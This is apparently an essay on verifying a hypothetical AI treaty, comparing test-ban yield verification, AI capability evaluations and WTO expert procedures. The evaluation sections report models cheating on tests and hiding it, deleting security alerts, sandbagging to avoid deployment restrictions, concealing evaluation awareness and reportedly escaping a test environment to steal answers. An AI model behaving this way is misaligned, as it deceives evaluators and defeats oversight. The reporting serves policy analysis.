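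Moscow suggested in July 1987 that each side measure a test at the other's site with both CORRTEX and seismic instruments. In the resulting Joint Verification Experiment, both sides took on-site measurements of two explosions, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. The first took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988 (White House statement of the same date, Reagan Library, 1988), and the second at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. The plan was to record both explosions with seismometers and use measurements of the shock wave to confirm the yields independently.

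The two explosions showed that inspectors could work at a rival's most secret sites, but did not settle how often they should return. Reagan's statement of 14 September (Reagan Library, 1988) called CORRTEX effective and urged the Soviet Union to accept its routine use. The Office of Technology Assessment had recommended using CORRTEX only to calibrate the site, after which seismometers would be about as accurate and foreign engineers would not need to be present. The final rules included both methods and on-site inspections. The treaty entered into force on 11 December 1990, according to the Arms Control Association, about seven weeks after the last Soviet nuclear test.

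Nobody could measure the earlier tests with a cable any more, but stations around the world had recorded them, so a better formula could be applied to the old recordings. The National Research Council wrote in 1997 that, thanks to Russian and American cooperation, yields at the major test sites were now known. Its formulas and those in Khalturin and colleagues both imply that a 150-kiloton test produced a magnitude about 0.4 units higher at Semipalatinsk than in Nevada. Sykes had used a slightly smaller correction of 0.35, and a larger correction gives smaller Soviet yields. The later evidence therefore favours the scientists who disputed the charge.

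### Calibrating on a known training run

If B's utilisation figure of 30% is right, A's assumption of 40% was the same kind of mistake as using the Nevada formula in Kazakhstan. A may have taken the 40% figure from its own data centres.

The two states could have prevented this by first training a small model together on B's chips, using code both had read and a number of operations both had agreed on. A would have estimated the compute from outside, using power and cooling, and compared its estimate with the known total. If the estimate was a third too high, A could have corrected its later figure from 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to 1.04 × 10²⁵. This would have settled the disagreement about the chips' speed, though not about whether the last ten days counted. They could then have repeated the test in A's data centre, which might have made it easier for B to accept.

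An AI treaty would need separate calibration runs for each type of chip and stage of training, just as the test ban protocol required separate data for each distinct kind of geology. A calibration on ordinary training would overstate the compute used in a practice stage like B's, where utilisation can be much lower.

The Soviets could not change the rock under Kazakhstan between tests, but B could cheat by changing its software overnight. If B deliberately wasted electricity during the joint run, A would conclude that B's chips do little work per megawatt and would underestimate every later run. A could reduce this risk by supplying the code, or by repeating the calibration at short notice on work that B was already doing.

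The comparison is weakest on detection. Seismic stations worldwide readily pick up a 150-kiloton explosion, so the two governments argued about the size of the tests and never about whether they had taken place. They could also reinterpret the recordings years later. A training run leaves no such record unless someone is already collecting power readings or machine logs.

Nuclear tests are hard to detect if they are small enough. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that a state might muffle an explosion of less than 10 kilotons by setting it off in a large underground cavity, and that below 1 or 2 kilotons monitors might not be able to tell a muffled test from a small earthquake. The 150-kiloton limit was far above that range, but some proposed compute limits are low enough that a training run could reach them and still be hard to detect. At 40% utilisation, 1,000 H100 chips could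 reach the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in MIRI's draft treaty in 29 days while drawing about one megawatt, a tenth of the minimum that satellites can reliably detect. Calibration would not help A with such a run, because A would have no signal to convert.

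## How could anyone show that a model crossed a capability line?

Seismologists and engineers who count operations measure a physical quantity, but experts applying a capability threshold have to find out what a model can do, and the answer depends on how they test it. Suppose the treaty also bans any model that can break into a company's network without human help, and A accuses B of having one.

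Evaluators could start with a task suite, a fixed set of problems that software usually marks. OpenAI used three suites to test the hacking ability of GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model it released in February 2026. One consists of security puzzles, another of known weaknesses in web applications, and the last of 15 simulated networks in which the model has to plan and carry out a whole attack. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says these networks are tidier than real ones and not well defended, so a high score is only indirect evidence about real attacks.

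Expert red-teaming is less predictable. Specialists try to get something dangerous out of the model and change their approach as they learn how it responds. US government specialists used GPT-5.3-Codex to look for unknown flaws in real software, and it was still producing new results after tens of hours. No task suite would have contained those flaws. But a second team might not be able to repeat the first team's success, which is a problem if the second team works for the other side in a dispute.

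An uplift study measures how much a model helps people by comparing volunteers who use it with others who have only, say, an internet search. This is the closest match to the wording of some company thresholds. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) sets one at the point where a model could significantly help people with a basic scientific or technical background make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A task suite tests the model alone, so it gives only indirect evidence of whether a novice would get further with it. But uplift studies are slow, and they also rely on stand-in tasks because nobody can ask volunteers to build a real weapon.

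### Why evaluators get different scores

Elicitation probably causes the most trouble. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU, publishes guidance for outside evaluators. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that without good elicitation, evaluators may miss abilities that a model does not show under its default settings.

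Elicitation includes setting a budget, usually a limit on how many tokens the model may use per attempt. *International joint testing exercise*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), reports that doubling the limit from 2.5 to 5 million tokens produced almost no extra successes in a joint exercise by several national institutes. But GPT-5.3-Codex was still making progress after 50 million tokens. A budget that is more than enough for one model can therefore be far too small for another.

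The test software can affect scores too. In the same exercise, the two models ran into bugs in the simulated computers on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. Those tasks were still solvable by other routes, but the bugs may have lowered the scores.

Then someone has to decide what counts as a success. OpenAI gives a model 16 attempts at each simulated network and records a pass if at least one works. A model with a 10% chance of success per attempt would pass with probability:

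1 − 0.9¹⁶ ≈ 81%

An evaluator who reported the average across attempts would give the same model 10%. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 of the 15 networks under the lenient rule. For the web applications, OpenAI averaged single attempts to measure consistency, and the model scored 90%.

Cheating makes scoring harder still. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model often exploited bugs in the test or broke the rules of the task. In one case it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The result depended almost entirely on how METR marked those attempts:

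| How METR marked cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | beyond the test's reliable range |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It still judged that the model was not far beyond its rivals, relying instead on the long-term trend and on scores that OpenAI had supplied.

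Two evaluators may also be testing different versions of a model under the same name. Developers often give outsiders a near-final version rather than the one they release, or a version without the safeguards that make it refuse dangerous requests. If test questions were in the training data, a problem known as contamination, the model may score higher than it would on questions it has never seen. Evaluators can reduce that risk by keeping their questions private, but then the developer cannot check whether they are fair.

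### Why a success proves more than a failure

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. A week later, two government evaluators, the UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They gave the model ten attempts at a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack once.

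That one success shows that K3 can take over a small, weakly defended network by itself, once someone has given it a way in. The nine failures do not change that, because an attacker can try again. They matter if the treaty defines the line by how reliably a model succeeds rather than by whether it can succeed at all. The best American models succeeded in six or seven attempts out of ten.

K3 also tried to build attacks from 41 known flaws in software used by the Chrome browser. It never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of its choice on the target. The strongest models did so on an average of 20 of the 41. If K3 had the same chance p of success on every task, its chance of failing all of them would be (1 − p)⁴¹, which falls to 5% when p is about 7%. The evaluators could therefore be fairly confident that its success rate is below about 7% on tasks of this kind with the same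 tools, prompts and budget, but the calculation doesn't show what K3 could do with better tools. For this reason, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the worst behaviour that testers find as only a lower bound on the worst possible. It concludes that current tests generally cannot rule out a harmful capability.

A success can also mislead if the model cheated. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it examined for cheating attempted it at least some of the time, and that the models did not reliably admit it when asked. An expert body would therefore have to read the record of what the model did before accepting a success. On a hacking test, cheating may itself be evidence of hacking ability. In one of OpenAI's simulated networks, GPT-5.3-Codex found a key in a log file and used it to delete the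 security alerts it had set off. OpenAI fixed the oversight and reran the test, and the model failed. B could fairly argue that its model never passed the intended test, while A could fairly respond that a real attacker would also delete alerts.

Models can also fail on purpose, which evaluators call sandbagging. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes did this on science questions. In some cases the model reasoned explicitly about avoiding restrictions on its deployment. Refusals can also hide what a model is able to do, so OpenAI counts them as successes when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold.

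Sandbagging is easier for a model that can tell when it is being tested, and newer models seem to be getting better at this. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, cites British tests in which one Claude model recognised evaluations more often than its predecessor but disclosed this less often. Apollo Research (2026) expects more capable models to be better at concealing this awareness. Reading a model's written reasoning may not solve the problem, since UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. A failed test was already weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, and evaluation awareness makes that evidence weaker.

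### Two laboratories and a line at 50%

Suppose the treaty bans any model that solves at least half of a certain class of hacking tasks. A's laboratory tests B's model on 100 tasks and it solves 58. B's own laboratory reports 44. The usual formula for a 95% interval, with p as the share solved and n as the number of tasks, is:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

- A's laboratory: 58% ± 9.7 points, or about 48% to 68%
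- B's laboratory: 44% ± 9.7 points, or about 34% to 54%

Both intervals include 50%, so neither laboratory has shown which side of the line the model is on. The laboratories' results differ by 14 points, with an interval of 0.3 to 27.7 points. That interval just excludes zero, so the laboratories probably were not measuring the same thing, but the result is borderline. A more cautious version of the test gives a 6.6% probability of a gap this large arising by chance, above the conventional 5% threshold.

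The higher score is probably the better guide to what the model can do, unless cheating or contamination inflated it. A model's success is stronger evidence that it has a capability than its failure is that it lacks one. Pooling the results gives 102 out of 200, or 51%, but if one laboratory used better tools or more tokens, that figure doesn't measure performance under either laboratory's conditions.

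The laboratories would learn more by comparing individual tasks. Suppose both used the same 100 tasks, and the model solved 40 in both laboratories, 18 only in A's and 4 only in B's. If neither laboratory's method had an advantage, a split of those 22 tasks at least this uneven would occur only about four times in a thousand. The laboratories now know that their methods differ and which 18 tasks to examine. The records show that B's laboratory cut the model off early on 12 of them and that a software bug interfered with another 3. On 2 more, the model had looked up the answer online in A's laboratory. B's laboratory reruns its 15 tasks properly and the model solves 11, which raises its score to 55. A's laboratory removes the 2 tasks with looked-up answers from its count and reports 56.

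The laboratories now agree, but they still cannot say whether the model is over the limit, because a score of 56 out of 100 tasks has an interval of about 46% to 66%. They need more tasks to tell. With 1,000, the margin of error would shrink to about 3 points, and a score of 56% would be clearly above the limit.

A joint protocol, agreed before anyone runs a test, would have avoided most of this argument. It would need to settle at least:

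- the exact version of the model, and whether its safeguards are on
- how to draw the tasks from a bank that B has not seen
- the token budget, the tools, and how long each laboratory may spend on improving its prompts
- how to mark cheating, refusals and broken tasks
- how many tasks to run, and which result counts as over the line.

The last item depends on the burden of proof, because a score of 56 out of 100 does not prove that the model is over the line or that it is under. The token budget is also partly a legal question. If the treaty bans models that "can" solve half the tasks but does not specify how many tokens they may use, scores of 44% on a small budget and 55% on a larger one may both be correct.

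The protocol should probably not dictate every prompt. NAAIMES recommends that evaluators always mark answers by the same criteria, but points out that they can learn little from a prompt that works badly on a model about what the model could do with a better one. Each laboratory could therefore look for the best prompts within the same limits on time and tokens.

National institutes have tried something like this on a small scale. In the hacking part of their joint exercise, British, Australian and EU evaluators tested two models, starting with shared settings of ten attempts per task and 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Each team then varied some of the settings. One model did worse when they made its output more random, while the other was largely unaffected. In another part, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, two AI judges disagreed with human judges in about 23% and 28% of cases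 and were usually more lenient. A treaty body would be unwise to rely on such a judge alone to score a disputed test.

The exercise covered few models and had little statistical power, as UK AISI acknowledges, but its purpose was to compare methods. It also took place among governments that wanted to cooperate. China does not belong to the network, and no participant risked being accused of anything.

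### Testing another country's models

CAISI, part of the US Commerce Department, has evaluated several Chinese models, and one evaluation comes close to the two-laboratory problem. By the developer's figures, DeepSeek V4 Pro was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI (2026) found that it performed more like GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

Both sets of scores can be accurate, because they come largely from different tests. On a public set of difficult science questions, DeepSeek's model scored 90% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On a programming test that CAISI built and kept private, the scores were 44% and 78%. The gap could be larger on the private test because DeepSeek's training data included public test questions, because the company reported the tests its model did best on, or because the model is worse at long programming tasks. The scores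 alone cannot show which explanation is right.

CAISI took several steps that make its evaluation more credible. It chose its set of tests in advance, used the settings that DeepSeek recommends, and reproduced DeepSeek's own score on the science questions to check that it was running the model correctly. It also reported a result that favoured DeepSeek, whose model was cheaper to run than a comparable American one on five of seven tests. However, DeepSeek cannot inspect the private programming test. CAISI also gave every model the same token limit, which makes the comparison fair but may not show the most that any one of them can do. It notes that its scores on one well-known programming test tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because its prompts, tools and budgets differ from theirs.

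The evaluation of Kimi K3 had a different weakness. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, the evaluators ran only some of their hacking tests, and they based K3's overall score on a single set of 41 tasks. They also switched off the American models' safeguards to measure those models' full ability. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, so refusals are unlikely to explain its lower scores.

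China would be unlikely to accept an office of the US Commerce Department as a neutral expert, however careful its methods, and the United States would presumably reject a Chinese ministry. In such a dispute, a third country can download a model with published weights and repeat the test, but secret models would need some form of secure testing.

### When a company cannot rule a capability out

AI companies have already had to decide what to do when tests are inconclusive. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), although it had not determined that the model had crossed the company's weapons threshold. Opus 4 had clearly outperformed an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some weapons-related tasks. Some outside red-teamers also reported that its behavior was different in kind from that of any model they had tested. Claude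 Sonnet 4, which improved more modestly, did not come close to the threshold.

Anthropic's policy made this decision easier, because it requires the stricter level if a model reaches a threshold or if the company has not yet established that the model is "sufficiently far below" it. The company did not need to prove that Opus 4 was dangerous. Anthropic said in its announcement that it might relax the safeguards if further testing showed that the model was below the threshold.

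Critics objected to another part of the decision, Anthropic's announcement that it had ruled out the need for the next level, ASL-4. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* pointed out that the company had promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, and that its current policy did not publicly define it. Anthropic replied that a revision in October 2024 had replaced the 2023 policy. Without a public definition, outsiders could hardly check the finding that the model did not need ASL-4.

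OpenAI used similar reasoning for GPT-5.3-Codex. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the model "hits 'high'" for cybersecurity in the company's safety framework, as Fortune (2026) reported. The system card is more cautious, stating that OpenAI had no definitive evidence of this but could not rule it out, because the model was the first to pass the thresholds on all three hacking suites. OpenAI regards those passes as necessary but not sufficient for a "High" rating. In tests by Irregular, an outside laboratory, the model succeeded in 86% of attempts at simulated network attacks but solved none of the challenges in a harder set of multi-stage scenarios.

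The dispute that followed was about what the rating required. A California law, SB 53, requires large AI companies to follow their own published safety frameworks. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI broke this law by releasing the model without the safeguards its framework requires against models deceiving their developers or sabotaging their work. Nolan (2026) reports both sides in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. OpenAI replied that its framework requires these safeguards only when a model has both strong hacking skills and long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for long periods), and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous, but Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, thought it was clear. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove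 the model lacked long-range autonomy. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

On the evidence, the Midas Project had a point. OpenAI admits in the system card that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. It applied safeguards for hacking because it could not rule the ability out, but applied none for autonomy because it had not found the ability, even though its tests for autonomy were weaker. Whether that broke the law depends on what the framework meant, which testing cannot settle.

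In July 2026 the argument shifted to OpenAI's highest level, "Critical", at which the company had pledged to halt development until it had adequate safeguards. Two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into another AI company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to the test. Several experts quoted in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…* (Nolan, 2026) thought the models had probably crossed the line. But the definition refers to previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and the Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, acknowledged that the ones used might not be severe enough. OpenAI did not say whether it considered the line crossed, and promised a technical report. Experts with access to the records could establish which flaws the models had exploited, but they would still need someone to tell them what "all severity levels"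 means.

### Contesting the presumption in the EU

The EU's AI Act lets a developer accept the compute count but dispute that its model is dangerous. Under Article 52, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model passing 10²⁵ FLOP, or of learning that it will. With the notification, the developer may argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficiently substantiated, it rejects them and the model remains classified as posing systemic risk.

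The developer has to show that a capability is absent, which is the hardest thing to show with tests. The Act makes this somewhat easier by defining the relevant capabilities as those that match or exceed the ones recorded in the most advanced models. A developer could therefore try to show that its model is well behind the leaders, much as CAISI did for DeepSeek, without proving that nobody could ever do harm with it. This approach would not work under a treaty that banned a fixed ability.

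The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from the EU's scientific panel. A developer must wait at least six months before asking it to reconsider such a designation, and must give objective, detailed and new reasons. The Commission, rather than a neutral expert body, makes all these decisions, though developers can challenge them in the EU's courts.

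The European Commission is still working out how outside evaluators should operate. Its *Call for participants*, published in November 2026, invites experts to a January 2027 workshop on evaluators who would work inside AI companies with access similar to an employee's. One question for the workshop is how to resolve disputes over what those evaluators may examine.

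## How do WTO panels use scientific experts?

A developer that disputes its classification under the EU's AI Act has to convince the European Commission, which is also the regulator. Governments in dispute would want a neutral party to hear the evidence, and the World Trade Organization (WTO) has provided one since 1995. In a typical case, one country blocks a food import because of a health risk, and the exporting country complains that the science behind the ban is weak. A panel of normally three people, mostly trade diplomats and lawyers, then has to rule. In the WTO's *United States – Continued Suspension* (2008), a dispute over hormones in beef, the panel admitted that it could not evaluate the scientific data itself and had therefore consulted scientists.

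### The rules on consulting experts

Most WTO disputes that involve scientific experts fall under the agreement on sanitary and phytosanitary measures (the SPS Agreement), which covers food safety and the health of animals and plants. Under Article 11.2, a panel facing scientific or technical issues should seek advice from experts it chooses in consultation with the parties. It may also set up an advisory group or consult an international organisation.

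The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade covers most other product rules, such as safety standards and labels. Article 14.2 allows a panel to set up a technical expert group, whether or not a party asks for one, and Annex 2 governs how the group works.

Article 13 of the WTO's dispute settlement rules allows a panel in any dispute to seek information or advice from anyone, or to ask an "expert review group" for a written report on a technical fact. The rules for these groups, in Appendix 4, closely resemble those in Annex 2. The panel sets the group's task. Officials of the disputing governments cannot be members, and their citizens can join only if both sides agree or the panel cannot find the expertise elsewhere. The group shows the parties a draft, considers their comments and delivers a final report, which does not bind the panel.

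WTO panels consult experts individually. By August 2022, no panel had ever set up an expert review group under Appendix 4, according to the WTO's Analytical Index, a guide to its case law. The panel in the first hormones case, *EC – Hormones*, chose individuals because it wanted to hear a range of opinions, and a group's joint report might have hidden their differences. The citizenship rule also does not apply to individual experts, and those in that case included nationals of each party. The Appellate Body, which used to hear appeals from panels, approved of consulting individuals in 1998. It let panels write their own rules for these consultations after discussing them with the parties.

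### From 71 names to six experts

A recent panel wrote such rules for a dispute over Costa Rica's restrictions on Mexican avocados. They appear in the WTO's *Costa Rica – Measures Concerning the Importation of Fresh Avocados from Mexico* (2022):

1. The panel decides whether it needs experts. Costa Rica thought it did not, because the dispute was mainly legal, but the panel's members lacked the scientific knowledge to do without them.
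2. The panel may ask international organisations and the parties for names. The parties may not contact the candidates about the dispute.
3. Candidates send their CVs and disclose financial, professional and family interests, work for advocacy groups, and public statements on the issue.
4. The parties comment and may raise "compelling objections". The panel then makes its choice, leaving out anyone it considers to have a conflict of interest.
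5. The panel sends the experts written questions, including some that the parties suggest. Experts answer only the questions they know enough about.
6. The parties comment in writing on the answers. Before any meeting, each expert receives these comments and the other experts' answers.
7. At the meeting, the parties question the experts through the panel, which may also let the experts question one another. The WTO's staff produce a full transcript for the experts and parties to check.

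Choosing the experts can be the hardest part, as it was in the second hormones case. The EU had banned meat from cattle treated with any of six growth hormones, and in 1998 it lost *EC – Hormones* to the United States and Canada. It then funded 17 new studies and passed a revised ban in 2003. The two countries thought the revised ban was no better and kept their trade sanctions, so the EU brought a case against them.

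The panel first asked three international bodies for names, which produced 11 available candidates. The parties disagreed so much about these that the panel asked them for more names. It then had 71 names, of whom 40 were available and 35 sent their CVs. At least one party objected to each candidate except one. The complaints included too little expertise, ties to a government involved in the dispute and money from drug companies. The panel chose six people four months after adopting its rules for consulting experts.

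### When an expert helped write the disputed assessment

The EU objected to two of the six experts, Jacques Boisseau and Alan Boobis. Both had been members of JECFA, an expert committee run jointly by the UN's food and health agencies. Boisseau had chaired the JECFA session that evaluated three of the hormones in 1999, and Boobis had been one of the session's two rapporteurs. JECFA had found enough evidence to assess the hormones, and international food standards relied on its work. The EU's case in the dispute was largely that JECFA's assessments were outdated or inadequate.

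The panel kept both men. It reasoned that people who knew JECFA's work from the inside would be especially useful, and that scientists are used to reviewing studies that contradict their own.

The Appellate Body disagreed, ruling that there were justifiable doubts about the two experts' impartiality and that the panel had denied the EU a fair process by consulting them. It accepted that both were highly qualified, and it expected experts to hold strong views. But the panel had asked them to judge the EU's assessment as well as explain JECFA's, and they had judged the EU's against JECFA's. When the United States asked whether there was enough evidence to assess five of the hormones, Boobis replied that at JECFA "in our view we had enough information".

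Under the 2008 WTO ruling, a panel must not appoint an expert if the facts, assessed objectively, are likely to affect that person's independence or raise justifiable doubts about it. Disclosing an interest does not automatically exclude an expert. Boobis had received funding from drug companies, but the Appellate Body rejected the EU's objection to this because the EU had not shown that the companies had links to makers of veterinary drugs or of the hormones. Work on a public committee was a worse problem than industry money because the parties were disputing the committee's conclusions.

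Canada warned that excluding such people might leave a panel with too few experts to cover every subject. The Appellate Body acknowledged the difficulty but held that it could not override the parties' right to a fair process.

An AI panel would face the same choice if state B claimed that a hacking test was badly designed. The people who wrote the test would know it best, but they would be the wrong people to judge that claim. The panel could ask them how the test works, much as the hormones panel put separate questions to JECFA, and have other experts assess B's criticism.

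### Reviewing a government's judgement

The Appellate Body also found that the panel had misunderstood its own job. A panel must neither repeat a government's whole risk assessment nor simply accept what the government says. The SPS Agreement requires governments to base health measures on a risk assessment, and *EC – Hormones* had established that the assessment may follow a minority scientific view from a qualified and respected source. The EU still lost that first case because its studies concerned the general cancer risk from hormones and did not examine the residues in meat from treated cattle.

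In 2008 the Appellate Body turned this into a series of questions:

- What science did the government rely on?
- Does it come from a qualified and respected source, and is it rigorous enough to count as legitimate science, even if most scientists disagree with it?
- Is the reasoning objective and coherent, so that the evidence supports the conclusions?
- Do the results justify the measure?

The hormones panel had instead surveyed its experts on what the science showed. It usually sided with the majority, or with whichever opinion seemed most specific and best argued. One expert, Dr Cogliano, said that scientific evidence had not shown whether oestradiol, one of the hormones, has a safe level. Each side was relying on a different assumption. This should have helped the EU, since it suggested that the EU's view was at least respectable. The panel quoted the statement but did not explain how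 it fitted with its ruling against the EU.

*Australia – Apples* (2010) showed that this kind of review can still be demanding. Australia had restricted imports of New Zealand apples, citing the risk of plant diseases and pests, and New Zealand challenged the restrictions. Australia wanted the panel to defer to its risk assessors' expert judgement where the evidence was uncertain. The Appellate Body held that a panel may examine the reasoning at each important step, and that assessors who rely on their own judgement must explain how they reached it. A panel can therefore reject an assessment whose conclusions do not follow from its evidence, though not merely because it prefers other science.

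### What a panel may leave to its experts

The Appellate Body has also limited how panels can use experts' answers. In *Japan – Agricultural Products II* (1999), the United States challenged a Japanese rule that required exporters to test a pest treatment separately on each variety of a fruit. The panel's experts described a possible alternative, measuring how much of the fumigation gas each variety absorbs, and the panel ruled against Japan partly on that basis. The Appellate Body reversed that finding because the United States had never proposed this alternative, and a complaining government must first present a basic case of its own. According to the Analytical Index, a panel may use experts to help it evaluate the parties' evidence and arguments, but not to make the complainant's case.

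Suppose A complained only about the number of chips in B's data centre, and the panel's experts then discovered unpublished synthetic data that put the training run over the limit. Under the rule in the Japanese case, the panel could not find a breach on that ground. The rule protects B from losing on a point that nobody had argued, but ignoring the discovery altogether seems too strict for a treaty meant to prevent dangerous training runs. The treaty's drafters could let A add the new claim and give B time to answer it.

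Panels must also answer the legal questions themselves. In *Australia – Apples*, the panel asked its experts whether allowing only mature apples without symptoms would achieve the level of protection that Australia had chosen. The Appellate Body had reservations about asking experts this. Experts can estimate how much risk would remain, but the panel must decide the legal question of whether that risk is low enough to meet the chosen level.

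Experts may also discuss matters other than science. In *India – Agricultural Products*, the Appellate Body allowed a panel to ask the World Organisation for Animal Health what the organisation's own code meant. An AI panel could similarly ask engineers what developers normally mean by a "training run".

### Recent cases and the missing appeal court

In the avocado dispute, Costa Rica feared that Mexican fruit would bring in sunblotch, a disease of avocado trees. Mexico replied that more than 20 years of trade had led to no reported cases. In April 2022 the panel found that Costa Rica's risk assessment lacked a sufficient scientific basis, and Costa Rica accepted the ruling (Reuters, *WTO panel largely backs Mexico in row with Costa Rica over avocados*).

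The case took a long time. According to Third World Network, Mexico requested consultations in March 2017, and the WTO's members set up the panel in December 2018. The panel reported more than three years later, although WTO rules allow nine months at most. The pandemic probably caused some of the delay, since the panel had to arrange remote meetings. In the second hormones case, the panel published its report two years and four months after adopting its rules on experts, and the appeal took another six and a half months.

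Costa Rica was the complainant in a more recent dispute, over Panama's restrictions on its strawberries, meat, dairy products and fruit. It requested consultations in January 2021 and a panel that August, according to the WTO's *Panama – Measures Concerning the Importation of Certain Products from Costa Rica* (2021). The panel consulted experts and ruled in December 2024, nearly four years after the dispute began. It found that Panama had based its restriction on pineapples on an unscientific risk assessment, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Panama Restrictions on Costa Rican Ag Violates WTO Rules Dispute Panel Says* (2024). It also found that Panama had delayed renewing the approvals of 16 Costa Rican meat and dairy plants, partly by failing to inspect them.

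Panama appealed in January 2025 (notice to the WTO, 2025), but the Appellate Body has not heard an appeal since 2019 because the United States has blocked the appointment of new members (Pahis, 2024, *Appeals after the Appellate Body*). A government that loses a panel ruling can therefore appeal "into the void" and leave the ruling without legal force. DairyNews.today's *Dairy Trade Conflict Between Panama and Costa Rica Awaits WTO Decision* reports that Panama kept its restrictions on dairy and meat after appealing. The United States also appealed into the void after a panel ruled in January 2026 against tax credits in its Inflation Reduction Act (Naidu, 2026, *Into the Void*).

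On 24 November 2026, a group of 132 members made its 102nd proposal to fill the vacancies on the Appellate Body, and the United States refused again. According to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026), the United States argues that the Appellate Body created rights and obligations that governments had never agreed to. Some members have agreed to send appeals in their disputes with each other to arbitrators instead. Members have also discussed making panel reports final.

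New panels still follow the Appellate Body's approach to reviewing health measures, as IISD's *Unappealable but not Unappealing* observes of one case. But unless both governments have agreed to arbitration, nobody can now correct a panel that chooses biased experts or asks them the wrong questions. Making panel reports final would stop governments from appealing to an Appellate Body that has no members, but it would make such mistakes permanent. An AI treaty could make the panel's ruling binding but still allow a short appeal, heard by members already in place, on whether the experts were impartial.

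Even a working appeal court may be unable to settle a scientific dispute. In 2008 the Appellate Body reversed the hormones panel's findings. But more than ten years after the first ruling on the hormones, it still could not decide whether the EU's revised ban was lawful, because the panel's analysis was too flawed and the parties disagreed about too many facts.

### How well would this work for AI?

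Suppose a panel applied the WTO's test to B's estimate that its chips ran at 30% of top speed. The panel might have to accept the figure because competent engineers produced it by a recognised method. For the same reasons, it might have to accept A's estimate of 40% if that were under review. A test that could accept either figure makes sense when governments have kept the right to decide how cautious to be about an uncertain risk. It does not help much with a compute threshold, because the chips performed a definite number of operations and the panel has to find out roughly what that number was.

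WTO panels also establish facts, such as whether Panama inspected the plants, but their experts mostly comment on documents. The experts in the avocado dispute could ask the parties for more information through the panel, but their procedure did not provide for visiting sites or running tests. Experts in an AI dispute would often need the authority to do both.

Panels' preference for consulting experts individually is also less convincing for measuring a training run, a task that looks better suited to an expert review group. Separate opinions help a panel see whether a minority view is respectable, but six separate estimates of a FLOP count would leave the panel to choose among them. A review group would have to compare methods and explain any remaining differences. It may also seek information from any source, and governments must answer its requests promptly and fully. No WTO panel had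 used such a group by 2022.

WTO review would be more useful where an AI treaty required a state to assess a model's risks before releasing it. A panel could check whether the evaluators were competent, whether they tested the abilities named in the treaty, and whether their results supported their conclusions. A state that submitted only general benchmark scores would have much the same problem as the EU had with its general cancer studies.

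The rule on minority science would need to change, however. At the WTO, it lets a government be more cautious than most scientists think necessary. Under an AI treaty, a state could use the same rule to release a model that most laboratories considered dangerous, as long as one respected laboratory considered it safe.

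## Who should appoint the experts, the parties or the tribunal?

WTO panels choose their own experts after consulting the governments in dispute. Most other international courts and tribunals leave the choice mainly to the parties. Each side then presents an expert it has chosen and paid, called a party-appointed expert. A court can instead choose a tribunal-appointed expert, usually after hearing the parties' views. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court for disputes between states, has used both methods since 2010.

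### Scientists whom nobody could question

In the *Pulp Mills* case, Argentina complained that Uruguay had authorised a pulp mill on their shared river without proper notice and that the mill was polluting the water. Both governments submitted a great deal of scientific evidence, but *Declaration of Judge Yusuf* points out that they had sampled the river with different techniques and at different places and depths, so their results were hard to compare.

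Some of the scientists spoke as counsel on their governments' legal teams, so the other side could not cross-examine them and the judges could not question them as they would a witness. In its 2010 judgment, the ICJ said it would have found expert witnesses more useful. It ruled that Uruguay had broken its duty to inform Argentina, but that the evidence did not establish pollution in breach of the treaty.

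Three judges voted against the finding on pollution. Two of them argued in *Joint Dissenting Opinion of Judges Al-Khasawneh and Simma* (2010) that the court had no sound way of knowing whether the mill had polluted the river. Judges cannot tell without help whether a two-dimensional or a three-dimensional model of a river is better, or what chain of causes leads to an algal bloom. The court could have asked the parties to call their scientists as witnesses, or appointed its own experts under Article 50 of its Statute. Instead, it relied on the burden of proof, and Argentina lost on points that the judges could not fully understand.

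This criticism is persuasive. If judges cannot follow A's calculation of utilisation, they may rule that A has failed to prove its case, even if the calculation is good.

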